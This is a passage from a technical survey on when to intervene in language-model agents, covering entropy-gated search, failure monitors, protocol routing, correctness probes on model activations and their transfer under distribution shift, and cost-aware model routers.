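The break-even condition for repair also applies to a whole set of tasks. If an agent would fail a share p of tasks on its own, and an intervention rescues a share r of those failures but ruins a share d of the successes, the intervention raises the success rate only when p > d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the variation in r and d to how well each agent handles interruption. They estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 points.

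They also tested the critic on ALFWorld, which it wasn't trained on. A pilot with 50 tasks and Qwen-3-8B gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 points. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Here a static classifier helped on a held-out task, although the gain was small. The pilot is weaker evidence for the prediction method because, at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes from which to estimate d.

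### One signal with opposite meanings

Many systems use extra computation when a model's token entropy is high, on the assumption that uncertain states benefit most. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three models in six environments: HotpotQA, WebShop (online shopping), FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), APPS (programming problems), TextWorldExpress (text-based household games) and Plancraft (planning how to craft items).

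The extra computation was a search that simulated several options in a copy of the environment and chose the one with the best score. In four environments, it compared five possible next actions, simulating each five times for three steps. The table gives the rank correlation between entropy and the benefit of searching. A positive value means searching helped more in uncertain states.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
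|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| TextWorldExpress | −0.290 | no usable data | no usable data |
| Plancraft | −0.016 | no usable data | −0.176 |

On FEVER, the correlation was −0.156 with Phi-3.5 and +0.428 with Llama-3.1. A rule that searches when entropy is high would choose good times to search with Llama-3.1 but bad times with Phi-3.5. The sign also differed between Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 on APPS. The reversal on HotpotQA is less certain, because the ordinary linear correlation for Phi-3.5 was not clearly different from zero.

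Different entropy scales cannot explain the reversals, because rank correlation depends only on order.

In the four environments where the search compared single actions, however, the benefit labels cannot distinguish a harmful search from a useless one. The search chose the action with the highest simulated score from five candidates, which included the agent's own action. The label recorded whether the chosen action scored higher than the agent's own, and it could never score lower. If all five actions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the search would appear to help 80% of the time. A negative correlation therefore means only that the search found a higher-scoring action less often in uncertain states.

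### The two-source model

Li, Huang and colleagues explain the reversals by dividing states into two kinds. In some, the agent lacks something it needs, such as the page that would settle a claim. Greater uncertainty there means that searching helps less, with a slope of −a. In others, the agent has several reasonable options that the search can compare, and greater uncertainty means that searching helps more, with a slope of +b. If a share p of states is of the first kind, the overall correlation is roughly

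ρ = (1 − p)b − pa = b − (a + b)p.

If a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, ρ is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = +0.23 when 30% of states lack necessary information, and −0.22 when 80% do. The sign changes when the share of such states, p, equals b/(a + b), or about 56%. Switching models can change p on the same task, because a model that can state a fact without looking it up doesn't need to find the page.

To test the explanation, the team changed how much evidence Qwen3-4B could find on HotpotQA:

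| Evidence | Correlation of benefit with entropy | Correlation of benefit with step number |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.041 | −0.494 |
| Restricted to a few passages | +0.119 | −0.608 |
| Correct evidence added to the prompt | +0.311 | −0.147 |

Adding the correct evidence raised the entropy correlation, as the model predicts. Restricting the evidence also raised it, which contradicts the model's prediction that it would fall. The experiment still supports the idea that available information affects the correlation.

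The first row also conflicts with the earlier table, which gives −0.327 for the same model and environment. Li, Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Switching from rank to linear correlation cannot account for it, since the linear figure is −0.138. The two analyses may have used different samples, but the step-number correlation is −0.494 in both.

Elsewhere in the paper, the correlation was −0.176 in early steps and −0.437 in late ones, which fits −0.327. But entropy alone predicted the benefit on HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.50, which fits −0.041 better. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, FEVER is better evidence for sign reversal than HotpotQA.

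The formula also leaves out differences between the groups in average entropy and average benefit, which can matter more than the slopes. With Qwen3-4B on TextWorldExpress, the correlation was +0.161 in early steps and +0.008 in late steps, but −0.290 for both combined. A weighted average of two positive numbers can't be negative, so the negative overall correlation must come from differences between early and late steps. Unlike a threshold on entropy alone, a gate that also uses the step number can account for these differences.

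### DIAL and the direction of the gate

DIAL, a method from Li, Huang and colleagues, learns the direction from data. For each combination of environment and model, it runs 50 episodes and decides at random whether to search at each step, because collecting data only in uncertain states would build in the assumption being tested. It then fits a logistic regression to the benefit labels, using features such as entropy, step number and the number of available actions, plus some proposed by a language model.

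In 16 of 18 combinations, DIAL had a higher success rate than six methods with a fixed direction or budget. To isolate the effect of direction, the team reversed the sign of every learned weight. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B, and the last column compares DIAL's token use with that of searching at every step.

| Environment | Never search | Always search | DIAL | DIAL reversed | DIAL's cost |
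|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 58.2% | 75% |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 20.6% | 45% |
| FEVER | 37.0% | 59.8% | 49.8% | 13.0% | 92% |
| TextWorldExpress | 67.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 84% |
| Plancraft | 29.8% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 59% |
| APPS | 60.5% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 72% |

Reversing the weights lowered scores by 23 to 37 points on HotpotQA, WebShop and FEVER, and by less than 3 points elsewhere. Direction clearly matters in those three environments. The reversed gate still did better than never searching on HotpotQA and WebShop, so among the three, the paper's claim that the wrong direction is worse than doing nothing holds only for FEVER.

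The constant policies are strong competitors. In five of the six environments, one of them had a higher success rate than DIAL. DIAL's main advantage is lower cost, and on WebShop it matched constant searching for less than half the tokens. On FEVER it saved only 8% of the tokens and lost 10 points. (Another table in the paper puts constant searching on FEVER at 99.8%, which would make the loss 50 points.)

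On Plancraft, where searching hurts performance, never searching scored 29.8% and DIAL scored 23.3%. The labels used to train its gate are a likely cause. DIAL uses the same short simulations to choose an action and to label whether it was an improvement, so an error that leads the search to a bad action can also give the gate a wrong label.

The search also uses the environment's own scoring, which on a question-answering task means comparing candidates with the correct answer. A deployed system would not have that information, so both the benefits and the best direction could differ.

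DIAL relearns its rule for every environment and model, so these tests don't show that it works on an unseen task. The results are evidence against reusing a fixed direction on a new task, but the study did not test reusing a learned gate.

### When to act, and which action to choose

In a larger experiment, *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of intervening at every step except the last in 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks. At each of these steps, it tested four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action from a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

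On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, 14 uncertainty scores together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the scores that were best at detecting failure were not the best at locating the steps where help worked. Across the scores, performance on these two tasks had a rank correlation of −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other.

A model's estimate of the probability that its own step is correct was among the weakest detectors of failure for one agent, and for the other it tended to be higher when the agent failed. It was still the most consistent predictor of where help worked, although its median rank correlation with the benefit within a failed run was only 0.15 for advice from past failures.

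The best moment to intervene also depended on the kind of help. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different kinds of help correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. For one agent on the same task, token entropy had opposite relationships with the benefit of advice and the benefit of a stronger model's action. A developer who changes the kind of help may therefore have to retrain the policy.

Help given at a random step of a successful run could also do harm, lowering the score by up to 0.14 on average for one agent and 0.32 for the other. Li, Duan and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured benefits of help and limited how often it could interrupt successful runs. With the monitor, the agent scored higher than it did unaided in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. DIAL beat the monitor in one setting, by 66.0 to 65.6.

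Choosing between methods of collaboration is a similar problem. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods with gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 56.3% of the test problems by answering directly (using an average of 18,200 tokens), 78.5% by correcting itself over several rounds (47,600 tokens), 84.9% by working as a team of planner, executor and reviewer (401,900 tokens), and 88.9% through a group discussion between copies of itself (622,100 tokens).

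After each direct answer, the model estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The table shows how well this estimate predicted four things. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the cases a score flags are real. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of all cases that are real.

| What the estimate predicts | Share of problems | AUROC | AUPRC |
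|---|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Some other method succeeds where the direct answer fails | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The team succeeds where cheaper methods fail | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Only the group discussion succeeds | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The fall in AUPRC from 0.90 to 0.10 exaggerates the difference. In every row, the AUPRC is about 1.9 to 2.5 times that of a random score, and most of the fall occurs because the last two cases are rare. The drop in AUROC from 0.88 to around 0.75 is a fairer measure. The estimate still contains some information about which method will help, but less than about failure.

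This pattern had exceptions. On two versions of a biology benchmark, gpt-oss-120b predicted even its own failures poorly (AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.61). On one version, Gemma-4-31B's estimate was better at predicting when only the group discussion would succeed (0.87) than at predicting failure (0.73).

Yang and colleagues also built a simple gate, which keeps the direct method if the model's confidence before answering is at least 70 out of 100 and otherwise uses self-correction. It solved 78.0% of the test problems with 45,000 tokens per problem. Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the gate used about 5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Choosing in hindsight the successful method that used the fewest tokens would have solved 92.4%.

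In another test, which held out whole competitions from training, trained routers that did not use difficulty ratings solved 73% to 78% of problems. A rule that chose, for each difficulty level, the method that most often succeeded with the least compute solved 68.7%, with far fewer tokens. The comparison doesn't include always using self-correction, which solved 78.8% of the full benchmark, so it is unclear whether the routers were worth using.

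### Whether an experiment can detect a benefit

An action can help only in cases that would otherwise fail, which limits what an experiment on an easy benchmark can show. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) applies this to gates that replace some of a model's answers. If the model makes m mistakes, a gate that leaves right answers alone can change at most m results.

Sethi's own test used 60 GSM8K problems, and the model got only four wrong. Even a gate that fixed all four would have missed the usual 0.05 significance level, because four changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.125 in a paired test. Reaching that level takes at least six such changes, which give 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.03. In the main comparison, three gates that checked answers before replacing them did not replace any on these problems, so the results do not show whether replacement works.

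In a smaller experiment with simulated household tasks, one confidence score ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.990. The policy that used it succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks as the unaided model but made 4.6 times as many model calls. The replacement actions may have been no better than the originals, or the gate may have rarely acted. Sethi did not record how often it did.

Reporting how many initial mistakes there were and how often the policy acted would reveal both problems. Tests often need to be larger, too. Sethi calculates that a paired comparison needs 157 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of five points.

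## Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

The scores in the earlier sections come mostly from a model's text or its token probabilities. A *correctness probe* instead uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. It takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can pick up information that the output lacks. But a probe is a static classifier that learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, which may be something other than correctness.

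### How a correctness probe is built

A developer builds a probe in five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers.
2. Label each of the model's answers as right or wrong, by comparing it with a reference, running tests on it or asking another language model to judge it.
3. Store the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B this is a list of 3,584 numbers, written h.
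4. Fit a classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes p = σ(θ·h + b), where θ holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Some probes use a small neural network instead.
5. Choose a threshold on p, and search, stop or hand over according to which side of it an answer falls.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built such probes to stop a chain of reasoning early. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the intermediate answer in each piece, and trained a small network on the activations at the end of each piece. Stopping once the probe's score passed a threshold saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

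A model's activations are not always better than its output for telling true answers from false ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while scores based on the output had 0.44 to 0.64. On three more ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true (0.93 to 0.95) worked about as well as using its activations (0.91 to 0.97).

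The text of a long answer can also be a good guide to whether the answer is right. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a probe predicted whether Qwen3-8B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems would end in a right answer, with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77.

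### Learning the task instead of correctness

Suppose a developer pools 100 questions from an easy task, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 from a hard task, of which it gets 30 right. A probe that only detects which task a question comes from would score every answer 0.9 on the easy task and 0.3 on the hard one.

The pool has 120 right answers, 75% of them from the easy task, and 80 wrong answers, 87.5% of them from the hard task. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, and a tie counts as half:

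| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Chance of this pair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 0.656 | 1 |
| Same task | Same task | 0.313 | ½ |
| Hard task | Easy task | 0.031 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81. All answers to the same task have the same score, so the AUROC within each task is 0.50.

Other common checks wouldn't reveal the problem either. The scores are perfectly calibrated on the pool, and a threshold of 0.5 makes the right decision on 80% of the answers. But suppose a third task produces activations that resemble the easy task's, and the model gets only half of its questions right. The probe would score every answer 0.9, so the system would accept them all, including the wrong half.

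Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured this effect on programming problems. They sampled up to ten programs per problem and computed the AUROC both over all programs and over pairs of programs for the same problem. They trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and at the end of the finished code.

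| Model | Position | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe without access to the program had almost the same pooled score as one with access, so most of the latter's apparent skill came from identifying problems the model tends to solve. That helps in deciding which problems need testing, but not in choosing between two programs for the same problem. For gpt-oss, access to the finished code improved the probe's score much more.

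### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Two papers described this problem before correctness probes became common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions. An image classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, may miss a cow on a beach. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Training is underspecified in this way when a shortcut and the intended rule do equally well on the training tasks, because nothing in the data then favours the intended rule.

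A probe can easily learn to recognise a task's format instead of the property it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations). The probes were 100% accurate, but each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would also score 100%.

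Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This was almost inevitable, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning were the same variable in their data, so removing one removed the other. The experiment shows that the original accuracy is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, but it does not rule out that the activations contain such information.

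*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, and varies the format separately from the kind of prompt. When real-use prompts were rewritten in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, an ordinary probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, this error rate fell to 7.2%.

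A classifier trained to defer cases can also learn a shortcut. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared systems that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye and defer some cases to a doctor. About 3% of the 101,442 images showed the disease. In one system, a small network received the outputs of several image classifiers and measures of their uncertainty, and learned either to diagnose or to defer.

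This system deferred mostly images with glaucoma. Deferring more of these makes some sense, because without deferral it was right on 98% of healthy eyes and only 44% of diseased ones. But as it deferred more images, its balanced accuracy on the rest eventually fell, probably because it deferred the clearest cases of glaucoma, which it would have diagnosed correctly, and kept the ones it would miss.

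The system also favoured diseased eyes on images with added blur or noise. Uncertainty thresholds, which are not trained on deferral decisions, mostly did better, although one of the five methods (dropout at test time) deferred poorly even on familiar images. The study covers one disease and only two trained deferral systems.

### ProbeDrift: five degrees of shift

Studies of correctness probes have reached conflicting conclusions about transfer, partly because they tested different kinds of shift. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a common test called ProbeDrift and used it to train over 2,000 probes. Three of its test sets have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have long answers, averaging about 37 words. Each probe trains on 1,800 examples, and only the source of those examples changes.

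ProbeDrift measures ranking with the *prediction-rejection ratio*, or PRR. The evaluator rejects answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected. If A is the area under this curve, then

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random),

where A_random is the area for random rejection and A_perfect the area for the best possible order. If half the answers are right, A_random is 0.5 and A_perfect is about 0.847, so a score with an area of 0.7 has a PRR of 0.58. A PRR of 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. Like AUROC, it does not show whether a particular threshold still works.

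The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, with TriviaQA as the example of a test set. The last column uses the middle-layer probe.

| Setting | Training data when the test set is TriviaQA | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| One dataset left out | Nine other datasets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
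| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | Summaries of conversations | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The untrained baseline is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. Its PRR on short answers is 0.57 in every setting because it uses no training data. In distribution, the middle-layer probe scores 0.06 higher, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would choose the probe. But the probe scores 0.11 lower than the baseline with just one dataset left out, and 0.25 lower in the last setting.

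More elaborate methods did no better. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods, four of which also used the baseline's probabilities. On short answers outside the training distribution, only one beat the baseline for Llama, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 with one dataset left out, and none did for Gemma-2-9B. Stacey and colleagues propose relying more on the baseline as inputs become less familiar. On long answers, however, the baseline was at chance too, with a PRR of −0.01, so it was not a reliable fallback.

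The five settings do not form a strict scale. Training on medical questions, nominally the same task, gave a lower PRR on short answers than training on summaries did. The settings also differ in answer length, subject and difficulty, and the study cannot show which of these matters most.

The main results come from one training run per setting, so they may slightly overstate the probes' performance. On a smaller set of three datasets, the middle-layer probe's PRR after training on a different task was 0.30 in the original run but averaged 0.22 over five runs. Repeating the training also produced a clear case of underspecification, in which runs that perform almost the same on familiar data perform very differently elsewhere. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of the last-layer probe's PRR across runs was 0.03 in distribution and 0.18 after training on a different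 task.

### Choices that matter mostly after a shift

Stacey and colleagues varied the probe's design to see which changes helped. The figures below are averages over Llama and Gemma on three datasets.

| Activations used | In distribution | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 |
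| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Averaging over tokens performed almost the same as using the last token of the answer in distribution, but clearly better after the change of task. The choice of layer also mattered far more after the shift. Larger probes helped little, and quadrupling the training data from the same sources raised the PRR of Llama's middle-layer probe on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

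*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that how well probes generalized to negated statements depended heavily on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same kind of statement, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well.

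How answers are labelled as right or wrong can completely change the conclusion. ProbeDrift mostly uses AlignScore, a small model's rating of how consistent an answer is with the reference. Stacey and colleagues also tried ratings from GPT-5. The next table gives the middle-layer probe's PRR for Llama on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers.

| Labels for training | Labels for testing | In distribution | One dataset left out | Different task |
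|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

When GPT-5's ratings supplied all the labels, the probe transferred moderately well, so AlignScore partly explains the near-chance results on long answers. The last row suggests that the two kinds of label measure quite different things on this dataset, since a probe trained on one could not predict the other even for familiar questions. In a check on news summaries, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-5 more often than with AlignScore, but the sample was only 50 pairs and the uncertainty was large.

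### When correctness changes direction

A probe may fail on a new task because the activations there contain no information about correctness, or because they encode it differently. Stacey and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset worked well, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but the relation between activations and correctness changed from one dataset to another.

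A linear probe learns a direction in a model's activation space and scores an answer by how far the answer's activations lie along that direction. Cho and colleagues compared the directions learned from TruthfulQA and from HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08. These probes judged answers supplied by the datasets, so the results may not apply to a model's own answers.

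Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did use models' own answers, on seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two similar sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's dataset. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers were less clearly separated. A probe trained on several tasks together can therefore easily learn to recognise the task, as in the worked example.

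But the angle between two probes is only a rough guide to transfer. A probe that uses only activation x₁ is at right angles to one that uses only x₂, yet the two rank a task's answers identically if x₁ and x₂ always rise together, and in exactly opposite order if one always falls when the other rises. Something like the second case must have happened on HaluEval, because a right angle alone would not explain an AUROC as low as 0.18. Azizian and colleagues' data show that the cosine of the angle accounted for 35% of the variation in how much performance the probes lost.

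Training on more tasks did not give Azizian and colleagues a direction that works everywhere. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them, did no better. Even the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' directions, found using labels from the new task, did not match a probe trained on that task.

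Cho and colleagues had more success with joint training. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC on the dataset left out, averaged over three datasets, rose from 0.66 with training on TruthfulQA alone to 0.91 with joint training. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Their test was probably easier, since the datasets supplied the answers and none of them involved mathematics. The gains were small for the three GPT-2 models, whose AUROCs stayed between 0.50 and 0.56.

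Other studies show that poor transfer is not universal:

- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on all its domains at once, and it did well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists for those domains, but this does not show that a developer could find it without data from the domain in question.
- *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether published probes for true and false statements had merely learned wording. In one transfer, from statements about cities to negated statements about translations, a classifier based on wording had an accuracy of 0.50, while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99.
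- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three datasets and found large differences between models. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. On average, Gemma's and Qwen's did worse than that guess.

If a probe no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, a conformal threshold cannot fix the ranking. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared the default threshold with a conformal one and with a stricter conformal method designed for new tasks.

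| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The strictest method stayed within the limit at the 80th percentile, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers. It also gave users limited protection, since 27% of the answers it accepted would be wrong if the model were right half the time and the average rates applied.

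### Transfer between kinds of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested their probes across three mathematics datasets and KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROC and then the calibration error for an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
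| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes moved between GSM8K and MATH with little loss in either ranking or calibration. From logic to mathematics, the ranking held up fairly well, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that this transfer is unreliable. On AIME, the logic probe ranked as well as one trained on AIME itself (0.80). The main problem was its calibration, with an error of up to 0.31, so a stopping threshold chosen on logic puzzles could behave very differently on mathematics. From mathematics to logic, the ranking was poor, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67 on that dataset.

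A threshold can also miss some kinds of failure much more often than others. Subhnil and colleagues repeatedly restarted Qwen3-8B from different points in its failed attempts to see whether it could still reach the right answer. With a threshold of 0.5, their probe wrongly accepted 47% of failures in which the model could still have recovered at every point tested, and 81% of failures in which a step partway through had made recovery very unlikely.

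The miss rate therefore depends on the mix of failures. If a task had only these two kinds, and the share of failures due to a ruinous step rose from 20% to 60%, the probe would miss 67% of failures instead of 54%, even if its miss rate for each kind stayed the same. Another probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to give the ruinous failures lower scores than the recoverable ones, so the activations alone do not determine which failures a probe will miss.

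### Which code signals survive

A probe that predicts whether a model's code will work could rely on prompt length, since longer problem descriptions often belong to harder problems. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested for this shortcut with Qwen3-4B on 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A probe on activations from the end of the prompt predicted whether the model's first program would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881. The AUROC was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every activation. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

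The probe's signal clearly reflects more than length. But the probe runs before the model writes anything, so it may measure how difficult the problem is for the model. Di Cicco also did not test it on another benchmark.

Campos and colleagues tested transfer, both to new programming languages and to a new benchmark. They also asked the model whether a program was correct and predicted whether its one-word verdict was right. The table shows the AUROC when the language changes between Python, C++ and Java. Confidence is the probability of the model's "Yes" when predicting whether the program passes, and the probability of whichever answer it gave when predicting whether its verdict is right.

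| Target | Model | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes its tests | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Program passes its tests | gpt-oss-20b | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| Model's verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| Model's verdict is right | gpt-oss-20b | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |

Confidence performed about the same across languages, but the probes lost much of their advantage over it in a new language. On gpt-oss, the program-correctness probe was then almost no better than confidence. The verdict probe kept a clear advantage, mainly because confidence was close to useless for that task.

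Verdict probes degraded more on a new benchmark. When Campos and colleagues trained them on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss. Probes for program correctness transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.575, compared with 0.688 and 0.649 for probes trained on BigCodeBench itself. Campos and colleagues attribute much of this transfer to the probes recognising problems the model tends to fail. Within a single problem, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 after a change of language.

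The verdict probe for Qwen3-Coder became more robust when it was limited to six directions in the activations, found by searching for ones that controlled the verdict. Copying the values of these directions from one example into another also transferred the first example's "Yes" or "No". The limited probe had an AUROC of 0.728 in new languages, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Six random directions gave only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of inputs does not explain the gain. But the method had no significant advantage on gpt-oss, and for Qwen3-Coder its AUROC fell to 0.485 in the move from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

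Probes can transfer better when they predict a property of the query. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it asks the system to change something, such as making a booking. For four models, the probes got all three right on 92% to 95% of 920 test queries. Of these queries, 400 came from subject areas held out of the main training scenarios and 200 came from different benchmarks.

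The training data probably helped, because each of the purpose-written scenarios included a query for each of the eight combinations of the three properties, so a query's subject was a poor guide to its labels. On a separate set of queries with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-based classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. But the labels follow fixed rules about the query's content, so predicting them is probably easier than predicting whether a model's answer is right.

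## Model routers and retrieval gates trained on the query

A probe that predicts a property of a query, such as whether it needs a calculation, can work well on new subjects. Routers also use only the query, but they predict which of several models will answer it correctly, and that depends on the models as much as on the query. Retrieval gates, which decide whether to search for documents, face a similar problem.

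### Training a router

A developer trains a typical router in four steps:

1. Run every candidate model on a set of training queries, and record the quality and cost of each answer.
2. Convert each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a text encoder that gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. Train a predictor that estimates each model's quality and cost from the embedding.
4. Send each new query to the model with the highest predicted *utility*,

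quality − λ × cost,

where λ is how much quality the developer would give up to save a dollar.

Suppose a cheap model has a predicted quality of 0.70 and costs $0.001 for a query, and a strong one has a predicted quality of 0.85 and costs $0.010. At λ = 10 their utilities are 0.69 and 0.75, so the router picks the strong model. At λ = 30 they are 0.67 and 0.55, so it picks the cheap one. The choice switches at λ = 0.15/0.009, or about 17.

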